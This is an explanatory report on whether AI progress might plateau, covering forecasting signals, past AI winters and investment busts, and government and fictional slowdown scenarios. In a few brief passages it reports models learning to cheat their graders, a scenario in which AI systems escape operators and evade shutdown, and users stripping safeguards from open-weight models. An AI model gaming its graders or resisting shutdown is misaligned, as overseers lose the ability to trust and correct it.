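Two of the six half-years were flat, and neither was part of a plateau. They were consecutive, and the causes of a lull, such as a wait for new chips, can easily last a year. This matters when applying the rule a second time. If flat half-years were independent, a second one would raise the probability of a plateau from 25% to 50%. If a first flat half-year made a second one 60% likely even without a plateau, the probability would rise only to 33%.

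A clear gain should change the forecast more than a flat half-year does. With the original numbers, a clear gain has a 10% chance during a plateau and a 70% chance otherwise, so seeing one cuts the probability of a plateau from 10% to under 2%. Secrecy makes flat periods less informative. If companies kept so many models internal that the public record would be flat 60% of the time even without a plateau, one flat half-year would raise the probability of a plateau only from 10% to 14%.

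### Signals worth waiting for

Product launches are a poor way to tell a plateau from a lull, but some other signals should differ between the two. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates.

| Signal | Evidence for a plateau | Evidence for a lull | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Several new base models barely improve | Loss keeps falling while products look flat | 15 to 18 months |
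| Time horizons | New models do no better on the same long tasks | Horizons jump again after a pause | 15 to 25 months |
| Returns to larger runs | Much larger runs disappoint at several companies | One company has a failed run | Months after each run, but big increases in scale may be years apart |
| Research efficiency | More compute and effort bring ever smaller gains | Experiments keep working but await a large run | A year or more, with inside access |

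Loss can give the earliest warning because developers can measure it before post-training begins. Kaplan says they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If big steps come five to six months apart, as OpenAI's last two did by gw's estimate, three disappointing steps in a row would take 15 to 18 months. But flat loss would not prove a plateau, as o3's gains over GPT-4o showed.

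Loss would also become a less reliable measure of ability if companies agreed to limit how low it could go. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that developers could game such a limit. They suggest that a very capable model could be made never to use the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its abilities.

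Time horizons are closer to what users care about but much noisier. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they would take 15 to 25 months to grow that much. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of the error they share and could reveal a plateau sooner. But in a January update to its tests, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and found that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks.

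Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise, but analysts still need enough models from before and after a change in pace to detect it. Epoch AI tests for such changes by fitting eight possible curves to the earlier data and checking how well each predicts later results, mainly over the next six months. It published its detailed report on the 2024 acceleration in April 2026, two years after the change. A complete stop would be easier to detect because the pace would change more.

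The most direct test of scaling would be to train a much bigger model with the same methods and compare its loss with the scaling law's prediction. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies don't publish how much compute they used. One disappointing run, such as Orion, isn't enough to establish a plateau, since poor data or engineering mistakes can also cause a run to disappoint.

Research efficiency could fall before capabilities flatten, as researchers work harder for each improvement, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. In a July note, METR (2026) explains that it is very difficult to run a reliable experiment comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI. Researchers' own estimates of the benefit range from about twofold to fourfold, and they were published with strong cautions. Even with inside access and a year of data, METR could only roughly estimate how much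 Anthropic's pace had changed.

### A published probability

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook for European decision-makers, gives a 5% chance that AI progress will plateau in the 36 months from August 2026, a 50% chance that it will continue at roughly the recent pace, and a 45% chance that it will accelerate. These are the institute's own judgments, not survey results. Its staff use AI tools to monitor news and developments, and human experts review the assessments.

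The institute defines a plateau as only marginal improvement over today's best models. Taken literally, this means almost all progress would have to have stopped in the summer of 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found capabilities still rising fast in November, so even a 5% chance now looks too high. But the institute also describes its plateau as a future in which rapid gains "do not continue at the same pace", which could include a slowdown. Its three options are meant to cover every possibility, yet progress at half the recent speed fits none of them well. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of slower progress, which could be much higher.

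The forecast also ends in August 2029, before the limits on spending would have their full effect. On the same assumptions as before, someone who accepted the 5% and then saw a flat half-year should raise that estimate to about 14%.

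## What earlier AI winters and investment busts left behind

AI researchers lost much of their funding in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s, largely because their programs could do too little. Investors in British railways in the 1840s and in telecom networks around 2000 lost fortunes even though the technology worked.

### Research without customers

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years", as the historian Thomas Haigh recalls in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). AI had almost no paying customers, so researchers depended on a few government agencies that believed such predictions. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money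 went to MIT and Stanford, and ARPA didn't ask for specific results.

Machine translation lost its support first. The US government had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a scientific committee found that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding then largely ended.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill found respectable work in the first two but little reason to fund the third. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

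Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, it faces 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A computer 1,000 times as fast could search only three steps further. Programs did well only when researchers had built detailed knowledge of a narrow subject into them.

*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. Confidence took almost a decade to return, and large-scale funding resumed only in 1983, with the £350 million Alvey programme for advanced computing. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the Science Research Council steered Lighthill beforehand, so it was not simply following independent advice. Haigh goes further and says that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from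 Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, which was pressing for an expensive American computer.

American cuts also had causes outside AI. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1969 and 1973 it restricted defence research to work with a military purpose. One of the few firm figures for what researchers lost comes from DARPA's speech-recognition programme. The agency spent $3 million a year on it for five years from 1971 and planned a second five-year project. One system, HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. But DARPA and the researchers disagreed about the tests, and the agency cancelled the second project, which would have cost $15 million at the same rate. IBM and other companies continued the research, and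 DARPA returned to it in 1984.

Haigh denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. The main American association for AI researchers had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. The funding cuts hit a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote most of the memoirs. Funding per researcher may still have fallen as membership grew. But if a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, Britain probably had one in the 1970s and the United States probably didn't.

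### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow job. The best-known, XCON, started with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into working computer configurations at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. DARPA also spent $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing Initiative, after promising Congress military uses such as self-driving vehicles.

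Expert systems turned out to need a lot of skilled maintenance. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and the software around them. Few other companies could afford that. The programs also became unreliable when a case fell outside their rules, and many automated too little of the job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is a small part of a doctor's work. If diagnosis takes up a tenth of the day, even a perfect program can free no more than a tenth of the doctor's time.

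The hardware market collapsed for a different reason. Several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Manufacturers had built only about 7,000 of them by 1988. Sun and other makers of general-purpose workstations had far more customers to pay for improvements, and by 1987 some of their machines ran Lisp equally well and cost less. This competition ruined the companies that sold Lisp machines, and a market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared in roughly a year.

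DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, and a new head of its computing office cut AI spending sharply. Haigh describes a slump of two decades, while Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s. They disagree partly about what to count, because useful work resumed long before "artificial intelligence" became a respectable label again. The winter also wasn't worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

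Much of the technology survived inside other products. Oracle added rule-processing to its databases, and Lisp's automatic memory management influenced Java, now one of the most widely used programming languages. Later research on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon built on work DARPA had funded. Other researchers kept working on neural networks under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning", and today's AI descends from their work rather than from expert systems.

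Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups sold both to large companies. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Investors' enthusiasm was therefore a poor guide to which product would last, and it mattered more whether an ordinary company could keep the product working.

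### The railway mania

Railways were a proven technology by the 1840s. The line between Liverpool and Manchester had carried passengers and freight successfully since 1830. In 1846 Parliament passed 263 acts setting up new railway companies, with 9,500 miles of proposed routes.

Investors in Britain's 1840s railway boom typically paid a small deposit on each share and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, but the companies kept demanding the promised money. Construction spending therefore kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or 7% of national income. By comparison, the four largest AI spenders' capital expenditure in 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP. Many railway shareholders had to sell other investments to pay for lines they no longer believed in, which added to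 the financial crisis of 1847.

About a third of the approved British railways never opened. George Hudson, the most powerful railway owner in the country, fell from power in 1849 after shareholders discovered that he had been paying dividends out of capital. Large companies such as the Great Western survived and absorbed smaller ones. Over the following decades the number of companies fell from more than 100 to a handful, and in 1923 the government grouped most of them into four.

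Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway at the end of 1845 and more than 6,000 five years later. Passengers and manufacturers gained because trains ran to many more towns. Little of this gain came from bankrupt owners selling track cheaply, since the big companies kept their lines and their shareholders put up with poor returns. Part of the money was wasted on lines that duplicated existing ones.

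### The telecom and dot-com bust

After the United States deregulated telecommunications in 1996, companies spent more than $500 billion in five years, most of it borrowed, on fibre-optic cables, switches and wireless networks. Many of them believed a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 2,000 in three years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, an eightfold increase over the same period.

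Engineers made the surplus worse by learning to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so that each cable could carry far more data. In 2002, by some estimates, less than 5% of the fibre in the United States was in use. Demand was growing quickly and the technology was improving quickly, yet the companies that built the networks were going bankrupt.

The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Almost 5,000 companies failed, according to The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?*, and telecom shares alone lost about $2 trillion. Global Crossing, which owned cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with more than $20 billion of assets on its books, and a controlling stake later sold for $250 million. WorldCom filed in July after an accounting fraud. Some operators had inflated their sales by swapping network capacity, much as circular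 deals can inflate sales in AI today.

In this bust, some buyers got infrastructure for a small fraction of what it cost to build. The Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost its American owner, Tyco, well over $2 billion. Long-distance capacity became about 90% cheaper within a few years, which helped video sites and Indian outsourcing companies grow. The new owners still had to buy modern equipment for the ends of the cables, but they didn't have to dig new trenches or lay new cable across the ocean.

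Output per hour of work across the US economy also kept growing, by about 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, compared with 2.2% in the 1990s. Fibre can account for only part of this, since companies were also reorganising their work around computers they had bought years earlier.

Even investors in the companies that succeeded could wait a decade or more to recover their losses. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% and took about ten years to regain their 1999 peak. Shares in Cisco, which sold the internet's switching equipment, did not pass their 2000 peak until December 2025.

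### What an AI bust would leave

*Thinking through an AI bubble* includes a scenario, modelled on fibre and railways, in which AI recovers quietly after a crash because the infrastructure is already there and open-source projects have made much of the know-how public. The comparison holds for some of what AI companies are buying, but not for the most expensive part.

| Bust | What lasted | What soon lost its value | Who gained |
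|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Programming methods, trained researchers | Lisp machines, rules that nobody maintained | Makers of ordinary software |
| Railways | Track, bridges, tunnels | Plans for unbuilt lines | Passengers, manufacturers, the largest companies |
| Telecoms | Trenches, fibre, undersea cables | Switches and transmission equipment | Internet companies, buyers of bankrupt networks |
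| AI (hypothetical) | Buildings, power connections, models, know-how | Chips | AI users, owners with little debt |

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $6 billion of it on chips and $4 billion on the building and its power supply, then goes bankrupt and leaves the site idle for four years. If the compute that a dollar buys keeps rising 1.5-fold a year, the same computing power would by then cost a fifth as much, so the chips would be worth at most $1.2 billion even if they had never been used. The rest of the site, with a life of 20 years, would still be worth about $3.2 billion. An undersea cable designed to last 25 years would lose only 16% of its value in the same period. Idle AI chips would therefore have to be put to use quickly, whereas fibre could lie unused until services such as YouTube created demand for it.

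The power connection could be the most valuable thing on the site, since a new one can take years to obtain, but its value depends on the location. A site near a city with good network links would suit many kinds of computing, while a remote one built for training runs might be worth little if no one needed it for training.

Trained models don't wear out, and copying one costs almost nothing. Users would keep their open-weight models, and a failed developer's creditors could sell its private ones to another company. This durability is a big advantage over XCON, which specialists had to maintain constantly. Models go out of date, though. One trained in 2026 would have no information about the tax rules of 2030 unless somebody retrained it or included the new rules in its input.

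Know-how can survive even when a boom leaves few lasting assets. The financial historian Will Quinn told The Hustle that about 400 small bicycle companies in Birmingham sold shares to the public in the 1890s, and that three-quarters of them were bankrupt about a year after the boom. Their work laid the foundation for the British car industry. AI know-how is partly public, but the leading companies keep their best training methods secret. If a developer closed and its staff left the field, some of that knowledge would be lost.

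### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI winters are a poor guide to what would happen now. In the 1970s a few officials could end a line of research by refusing a grant, and in the 1980s most customers were still experimenting with the technology. Today more than a billion people use AI, and Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in a single quarter. Customers would keep paying for tools they found useful, so an investment bust would be much less likely to lead to a long winter.

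But mass use and large revenue wouldn't protect investors. Internet use kept growing throughout the telecom bust, and railway traffic grew while railway shares collapsed. In both cases, the companies needed demand to grow faster than it did. The best-supported lesson from these busts is that the technology survives, but a survey of famous bubbles makes survival look more certain than it is, because people remember the railways and the internet for having succeeded. *Thinking through an AI bubble* also mentions the pneumatic tubes that once carried messages under European cities and have mostly disappeared.

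Consolidation is also likely, because a company that buys a data centre out of bankruptcy can charge less than one that is still paying for its own. Productivity gains could continue or speed up after a crash, as they did after 2000, while employers work out how to use what they already have. The gains would be smaller if the products still needed a person to check everything. Cheap computing power would not solve that problem, which also contributed to the failure of expert systems.

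Improving AI after a bust would probably also take more new spending than improving railways or fibre did. A finished railway could carry more passengers for decades with modest extra spending, and engineers could upgrade a fibre cable by replacing the equipment at its ends. After an AI bust, companies could run existing models cheaply on a bankrupt rival's chips. But to train much better models, they would probably need new chips within a few years, and would have to raise the money from investors who had just lost a lot.

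## Plateau scenarios from governments and institutes

Several governments and research institutes have written scenarios in which AI progress stalls or slows. Officials use them to test plans. For example, a ministry that wants AI agents to run its tax helpline can ask how it would cope if the agents of 2030 were little better than today's. These scenarios usually come in sets of four or five contrasting futures, and the standard way of building a set almost guarantees that at least one will have low progress. The inclusion of a low-progress scenario is therefore weak evidence that anyone expects it to happen.

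### How to build a set of futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is a typical set. The office, which advises British ministers, wrote it in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It started with five critical uncertainties, which are very important factors with uncertain outcomes: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

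The Government Office for Science's successor report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes the remaining steps. Staff defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five factors, which gave 32 possible futures. They compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that were incoherent or implausible, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each. The 2026 set keeps most of the earlier themes, adds the effect on jobs as a sixth factor and scores every factor from 1 to 5.

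The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, narrowed 25 factors to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of them. The Centre grouped the remaining combinations into about ten clusters. After feedback from 20 experts, it published five scenarios with two endings each.

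The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a simpler version of the method that crosses two axes, AI progress and the development of workers' skills, so two of its four futures have slower progress by design. The longer method also tends to produce low-capability scenarios, because almost every list of uncertainties includes capability, one of its extremes is always low, and experts who want a diverse set of scenarios will keep at least one low case. Neither the British office nor the Centre estimated how likely its scenarios were.

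Discarding scenarios can also determine part of the narrative in advance. The Centre excluded all futures with an escalating US–China AI race but no automated AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. Its plateau scenario therefore couldn't include an arms race, so the fading of the race in the narrative is a result of this rule and is not evidence about geopolitics. The Centre also excluded futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It says these futures aren't unlikely, but it left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers.

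### What stops progress

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the Centre's low-progress scenario, "Plateau", in unusual detail. The scenario rests on four assumptions. Developers use up the good text on the internet, and AI-generated text proves an expensive and poor substitute. Agents trained with verifiers, which are programs that grade their attempts, learn to fool the verifiers instead of mastering the task. Businesses need years to fit AI into complicated work. Investors, worried by geopolitical tension and disappointed by slow results, stop paying for huge new data centres.

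The story starts in mid-2025. By the end of that year, accountants use AI agents daily to reconcile financial statements, but general-purpose agents get lost on irrelevant websites, and models still give wrong answers, such as that bowling balls float. A trade war raises the cost of American data centres, and analysts expect a US recession. In mid-2026 the largest public models take well over 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4. Training on this scale is possible only because companies had financed the data centres before the downturn.

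AI agents now write verifiers too, but these are even easier to fool, and each new field needs its own verifiers. By late 2026 progress has flattened. Developers focus on shrinking existing models to run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt open models to their languages. At the start of 2027 FrontierAI, a fictional market leader, gambles on one more training run, with five times the compute used to train any public model.

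In "Plateau", the models stop improving, agents stay unreliable and the money runs out. This makes a convincing story, but a reader can't tell which of the three disappointments would have been enough alone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead lists several possible causes for the "Progress Stalls" scenario in its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), without choosing among them. They include weak returns to larger models, limits on compute or data, government policy and a collapse in investment. Bengio and colleagues drew on this research when they wrote in their safety report that a plateau by 2030 was plausible.

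The OECD also gives arguments for and against a plateau. It cites signs that larger models were already gaining less than developers had hoped, and the risk that reasoning skills won't spread beyond mathematics and coding. But it also says that some useful new algorithms will probably appear within five years, and that scaling would still improve models even if the gains were disappointing. The arguments against a plateau are stronger, because almost every source of improvement would have to fail at once to cause one.

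The OECD cites passenger aircraft as a precedent for a plateau. Their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. So a rapidly improving technology can stop improving on its most visible measure and remain very useful. But nobody has identified a barrier for AI comparable to the sound barrier, which engineers could describe before airliners reached it.

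Two scenarios in the 2026 British set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have low progress, with a slowdown after 2028. In Slow Burn, the causes are shortages of compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data about specialised work. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia and export controls disrupt the supply of chips. An early plateau would probably need an outside shock of this kind, but the office assumes only a slowdown even here.

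### What AI can do by 2030

The OECD quantifies the difference between a plateau and a slowdown. For "Progress Stalls", it doubled the time horizons that models had reached when it made its estimates. For "Progress Slows", it assumed that horizons keep doubling but that each doubling takes 30% longer than before. The table shows the resulting horizons in mid-2030 at a 50% success rate. For driving, the horizon is the time a car travels without human intervention.

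| Kind of task | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 1 day | More than a month |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer for a set goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Finding things on real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

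Even when the length of tasks AI can handle doubles more slowly, the gains add up over several years. In Progress Slows, an AI system can do a morning's office work on a computer, a task 60 times as long as the form-filling it can handle in Progress Stalls. "Slower AI progress" could describe either scenario, so plans for it need to specify which one they assume.

The OECD also considers stalls in which some capabilities improve while others don't. In one variant of Progress Stalls, models become much better at narrow work such as proving theorems or supporting medical diagnoses, but can't link tasks together. In another, they learn to check their own progress and can run simple errands on a computer, but remain uncreative.

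The British scenarios start from a much higher level of AI capability. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, beats experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. It is as good as a competent assistant at well-defined jobs. People are still better at strategy, negotiation and setting goals, and they occasionally have to step in.

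This is close to Progress Slows, and some of the wording is nearly the same. Hamish Hobbs, who is listed first on the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and advised on the 2026 British set. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had been fully independent.

### Similar models, different consequences

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe almost identical AI systems, often using the same sentences. They differ mainly in who has the models. The table gives scores for both and for "AI Disappoints", the low-progress scenario in the 2023 set.

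| Factor | What a high score means in the 2026 set | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access | Many developers compete, and anyone can afford the best models | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Security | AI acts as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | AI is everywhere and works with little supervision | 2 | 1 | 3 |
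| Labour displacement | AI mainly replaces workers | No separate score | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws about as fast as attackers exploit them. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match the best private ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Criminals and governments run weeks-long automated hacking campaigns. Some AI systems escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown. These escapes are hard to reconcile with the scenario's description of AI that needs regular human help, and the Government Office for Science doesn't explain how both can be true.

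The Centre's two endings depend on whether FrontierAI's gamble succeeds. In "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly more reliable. The chief executive mentions a possible AI winter in an interview, AI shares plunge, and many start-ups close or become consultancies. Yet coding assistants, research tools and AI companions each have tens of millions of users, and doctors learn to check AI diagnoses against their own. Cautious investors return during 2028, and by 2029 people see AI as an ordinary tool. Despite its title, this ending is a plateau with a short investment bust, since funding recovers too soon for an AI winter.

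In "Decentralised Mayhem" the gamble succeeds, and the new model works reliably for long periods. Four months later OmniAI, a fictional American company, releases an open-weight rival with protection against harmful retraining, but withholds the software that turns the model into an agent. Hobbyists soon write the missing software, and in December 2027 a research collective breaks the protection without making the model worse. Ransomware then spreads through shops, logistics companies and town halls. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they can't recall the copies already online.

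In the second ending, progress pauses in late 2026 and resumes in mid-2027, so it is a lull rather than a plateau. Policymakers in the story make things worse by treating the breakthrough as an isolated success. The ending is useful because officials in a real stall would also have to decide how long to keep preparing for the next advance.

Share prices fall in most of these futures, but for different reasons. In A Bright Winter, a failed training run causes the crash. In Open Frontier, customers discover in 2028 that cheap open models are good enough for most work, so the leading developers lose value even though their models are still the best. Slow Burn also has a market correction in 2028, which reduces credit and business investment in Britain but doesn't cause a recession. Large technology companies survive in all three. None of the three scenarios includes the size of the fall, so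 a finance ministry would need other figures to test a budget.

Jobs depend on adoption as well as capability. Slow Burn assumes that AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early 20th century, and the people who lose work are mostly junior staff with routine duties. Open Frontier assumes that AI spreads at the pace of the internet in the early 2000s, and technology, finance and professional services firms lay off many junior employees and some middle managers. They usually find new jobs, but often at much lower pay. In both scenarios, health and education lose few jobs. Özcan and colleagues say much less about employment, noting only that slower change gives most people time to adapt.

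AI Disappoints goes further and leaves most jobs untouched. In workshops with 32 members of the public, participants preferred it to the other four futures in the 2023 set. One said, "This is more 'society is still here, and jobs are still here'". They preferred it partly because the office had deliberately left out any largely pleasant scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is less reassuring about a stall. One of its main conclusions is that AI futures without disruption are unlikely, because even today's systems would change work and culture if everybody used them.

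The British and Brussels teams disagree most about which countries would benefit. In both British scenarios, a slowdown helps China because competition shifts from having the best model to cheap energy, factories and low prices. In "Open Frontier", most countries outside the United States and Europe depend on Chinese AI. In the Brussels team's "Plateau", Europe catches up thanks to public money, Middle Eastern investors and free American models. The Chinese advantage is more plausible, since Chinese companies already publish many of the leading open-weight models and would benefit from a price war.

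### Dates that have passed

Parts of all these scenario sets are now out of date. A wrong date doesn't refute a scenario, but there is no point in testing a policy against a future that can no longer happen.

The AI Disappoints scenario includes an "AI bust" in 2025. Delays to several well-known products cause a brief financial crisis, many start-ups fail, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. In reality, the big technology companies spent more on AI in 2025 than in any earlier year. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the 2026 British report.

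"Plateau" went out of date sooner. It received no new material after April 2025, and events had diverged from it by the end of that year. In the scenario, funding for large data centres becomes scarce, but the biggest spenders are still raising their capital expenditure quickly. The scenario also has one European company nearly catching up with the American and Chinese leaders, which none did. Progress flattens by late 2026 in the scenario, but OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster then than before.

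The scenario's account of how training goes wrong has held up better than its dates. Coding agents did become routine by mid-2026, and models do learn to cheat their graders, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. It is still unclear how far skills from checkable tasks carry over to other work. A writer could move the stall to 2029 and keep much of the original mechanism.

The numbers in Progress Stalls went out of date almost at once. The OECD paper, published on February 3, 2026, gives the scenario a software horizon of four hours in 2030. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about three times as long, and even the bottom of its range was above four hours. Models may also have passed the 2030 software figure in Progress Slows during 2026. With a doubling every four months, a 12-hour horizon in February would become two working days by April and 48 hours by October.

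These comparisons are fairest for software, where the evidence is best. The OECD's figures for robots and general computer use could still prove realistic, and a stall in those fields would disappoint many customers even if AI kept improving at programming.

### A rising floor

Every new set has to start from what AI can already do, and this has pushed the low-progress case upwards.

| Scenario | Published | When progress stalls or slows | What AI can do by the end |
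|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | April 2025, written in 2023 | During the 2020s, with a bust in 2025 | Makes factual errors and struggles with tasks of several steps |
| Plateau, ending in A Bright Winter | July 2025 | Late 2026 | Helps with coding, research and diagnosis, under supervision |
| Progress Stalls | February 2026 | Soon after 2025 | Finishes four-hour software tasks half the time |
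| Slow Burn and Open Frontier | June 2026 | After 2028 | Writes nearly all code and finishes software tasks that take people days |

The assumed date of the stall hasn't moved steadily. The OECD's date had already passed when its paper came out, while the British office now allows for more than two further years of rapid progress. The 2028 date is the easiest in the table to defend, because it is close to when capital spending will no longer be able to grow.

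The level of ability has changed more than the date. In the 2023 set, a capability score of 1 meant AI that had barely moved beyond the chatbots and image generators of the time. In the 2026 set, the same score means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026. The scores are relative to the year of writing, so they can't be compared between the sets. For example, the adoption score falls from 2 in AI Disappoints to 1 in Slow Burn, although Slow Burn describes wider use.

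An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with its nearest predecessor. Slow Burn replaces AI Disappoints, and the office says it better reflects that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". Even if the models improved little, companies could find better ways to build them into products. Open Frontier's predecessor is AI Wild West, which had a capability score of 3. The office lowered the score to 1 to make the scenario a slowdown, but the AI systems in Open Frontier are almost certainly more capable than the "moderately capable" ones in AI Wild West.

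Updating the low case is sensible, because AI can already handle tasks with several steps and will still be able to in 2030 unless people stop using it. But the office went further than it needed to by requiring large gains even at the lowest score. As a result, no British scenario now describes a plateau, in which the best AI of 2030 is about as good as that of 2026. Such a future looks unlikely, but stress tests are partly meant for unlikely futures, and this one would be easy to write because the models' abilities are already known.

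The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios leave strategy and open-ended work to skilled people, and that assumption still looks realistic. Epoch AI recently tested models on its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee.

People who use a set of scenarios may leave out the ones with slow AI progress. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its own plans, it assumed advanced AI and kept only the three futures with faster progress, reasoning that the health service needed to work out how to use such AI and benefit from it. The exercise would not have shown officials that a plan relying on AI to do most of a hospital's paperwork unsupervised would fail in Slow Burn, where the systems still need regular human help.

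## Plateau and bust stories by individual writers

A few individuals have written fiction or timelines with specific dates in which AI disappoints. The three longest appeared in spring 2025, around the time of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Two were direct replies to *AI 2027*, and the third, *Slopworld 2035*, was partly a protest against stories of that kind.

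### Mediocre AI in charge

In *Slopworld 2035*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, AI ruins the world without becoming very good. By the late 2020s, only enthusiasm for AI keeps the economy afloat, but models improve quickly only in fields with plenty of good data. Investors have paid for machines that can replace experts, so AI companies replace the experts anyway and insist that the results are just as good.

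Vastum, a fictional corporation, buys an architecture firm and fires 99% of its architects. A property developer then designs an apartment block by chatting with Vastum's AI, which does little more than fill in a form. Low-paid workers in India secretly take over when a customer gets frustrated, and a conventional program turns the form into a building made of standard rooms. The finished block has no boiler room, its basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, and black mould grows in the apartments. The developer still makes a bigger profit than usual because Vastum charges so little, and investors cover Vastum's losses.

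This is the most convincing part of the story, because titotal explains who bears the losses from mistakes. A law firm has a reason to check AI's work if the firm must pay for the errors. In *Slopworld 2035* the tenants bear the losses, a housing shortage leaves them nowhere else to go, and the government has waived almost all of the builders' liability. Nobody with the power to order a proper check would gain from one, so bad products can stay on the market for years.

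The later steps require many more institutions to fail. AI companies turn the public against academics who object, and schools replace teachers with chatbots. As experts disappear, the models have less expert work to learn from, so they get worse. Planes crash after 90% of air traffic controllers lose their jobs. Finally, an AI enthusiast in charge of military reform connects an AI warning system to the nuclear launch system. The warning system did well in more than a million hours of simulations, but it mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

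titotal gives real examples for each ingredient:

| Ingredient | Evidence | How well it supports the story |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pass off human work as AI | Workers in India reviewed 70% of purchases at Amazon's "automatic" shops | Well, though this is hard to do for billions of cheap queries |
| Employers replace people too early | An eating-disorder charity's chatbot advised people to lose weight | Partly, since the charity soon withdrew it |
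| AI lowers skilled workers' pay | A translator gets a lower rate for correcting poor AI translations, which takes nearly as long as translating | One case, from titotal's girlfriend |
| People lose the ability to think critically | Heavier users of AI scored lower on a test of critical thinking | Weakly, since weaker thinkers may simply use AI more |
| Governments rely on AI | British officials use it to summarise responses to public consultations | Weakly, since this is far from controlling weapons |

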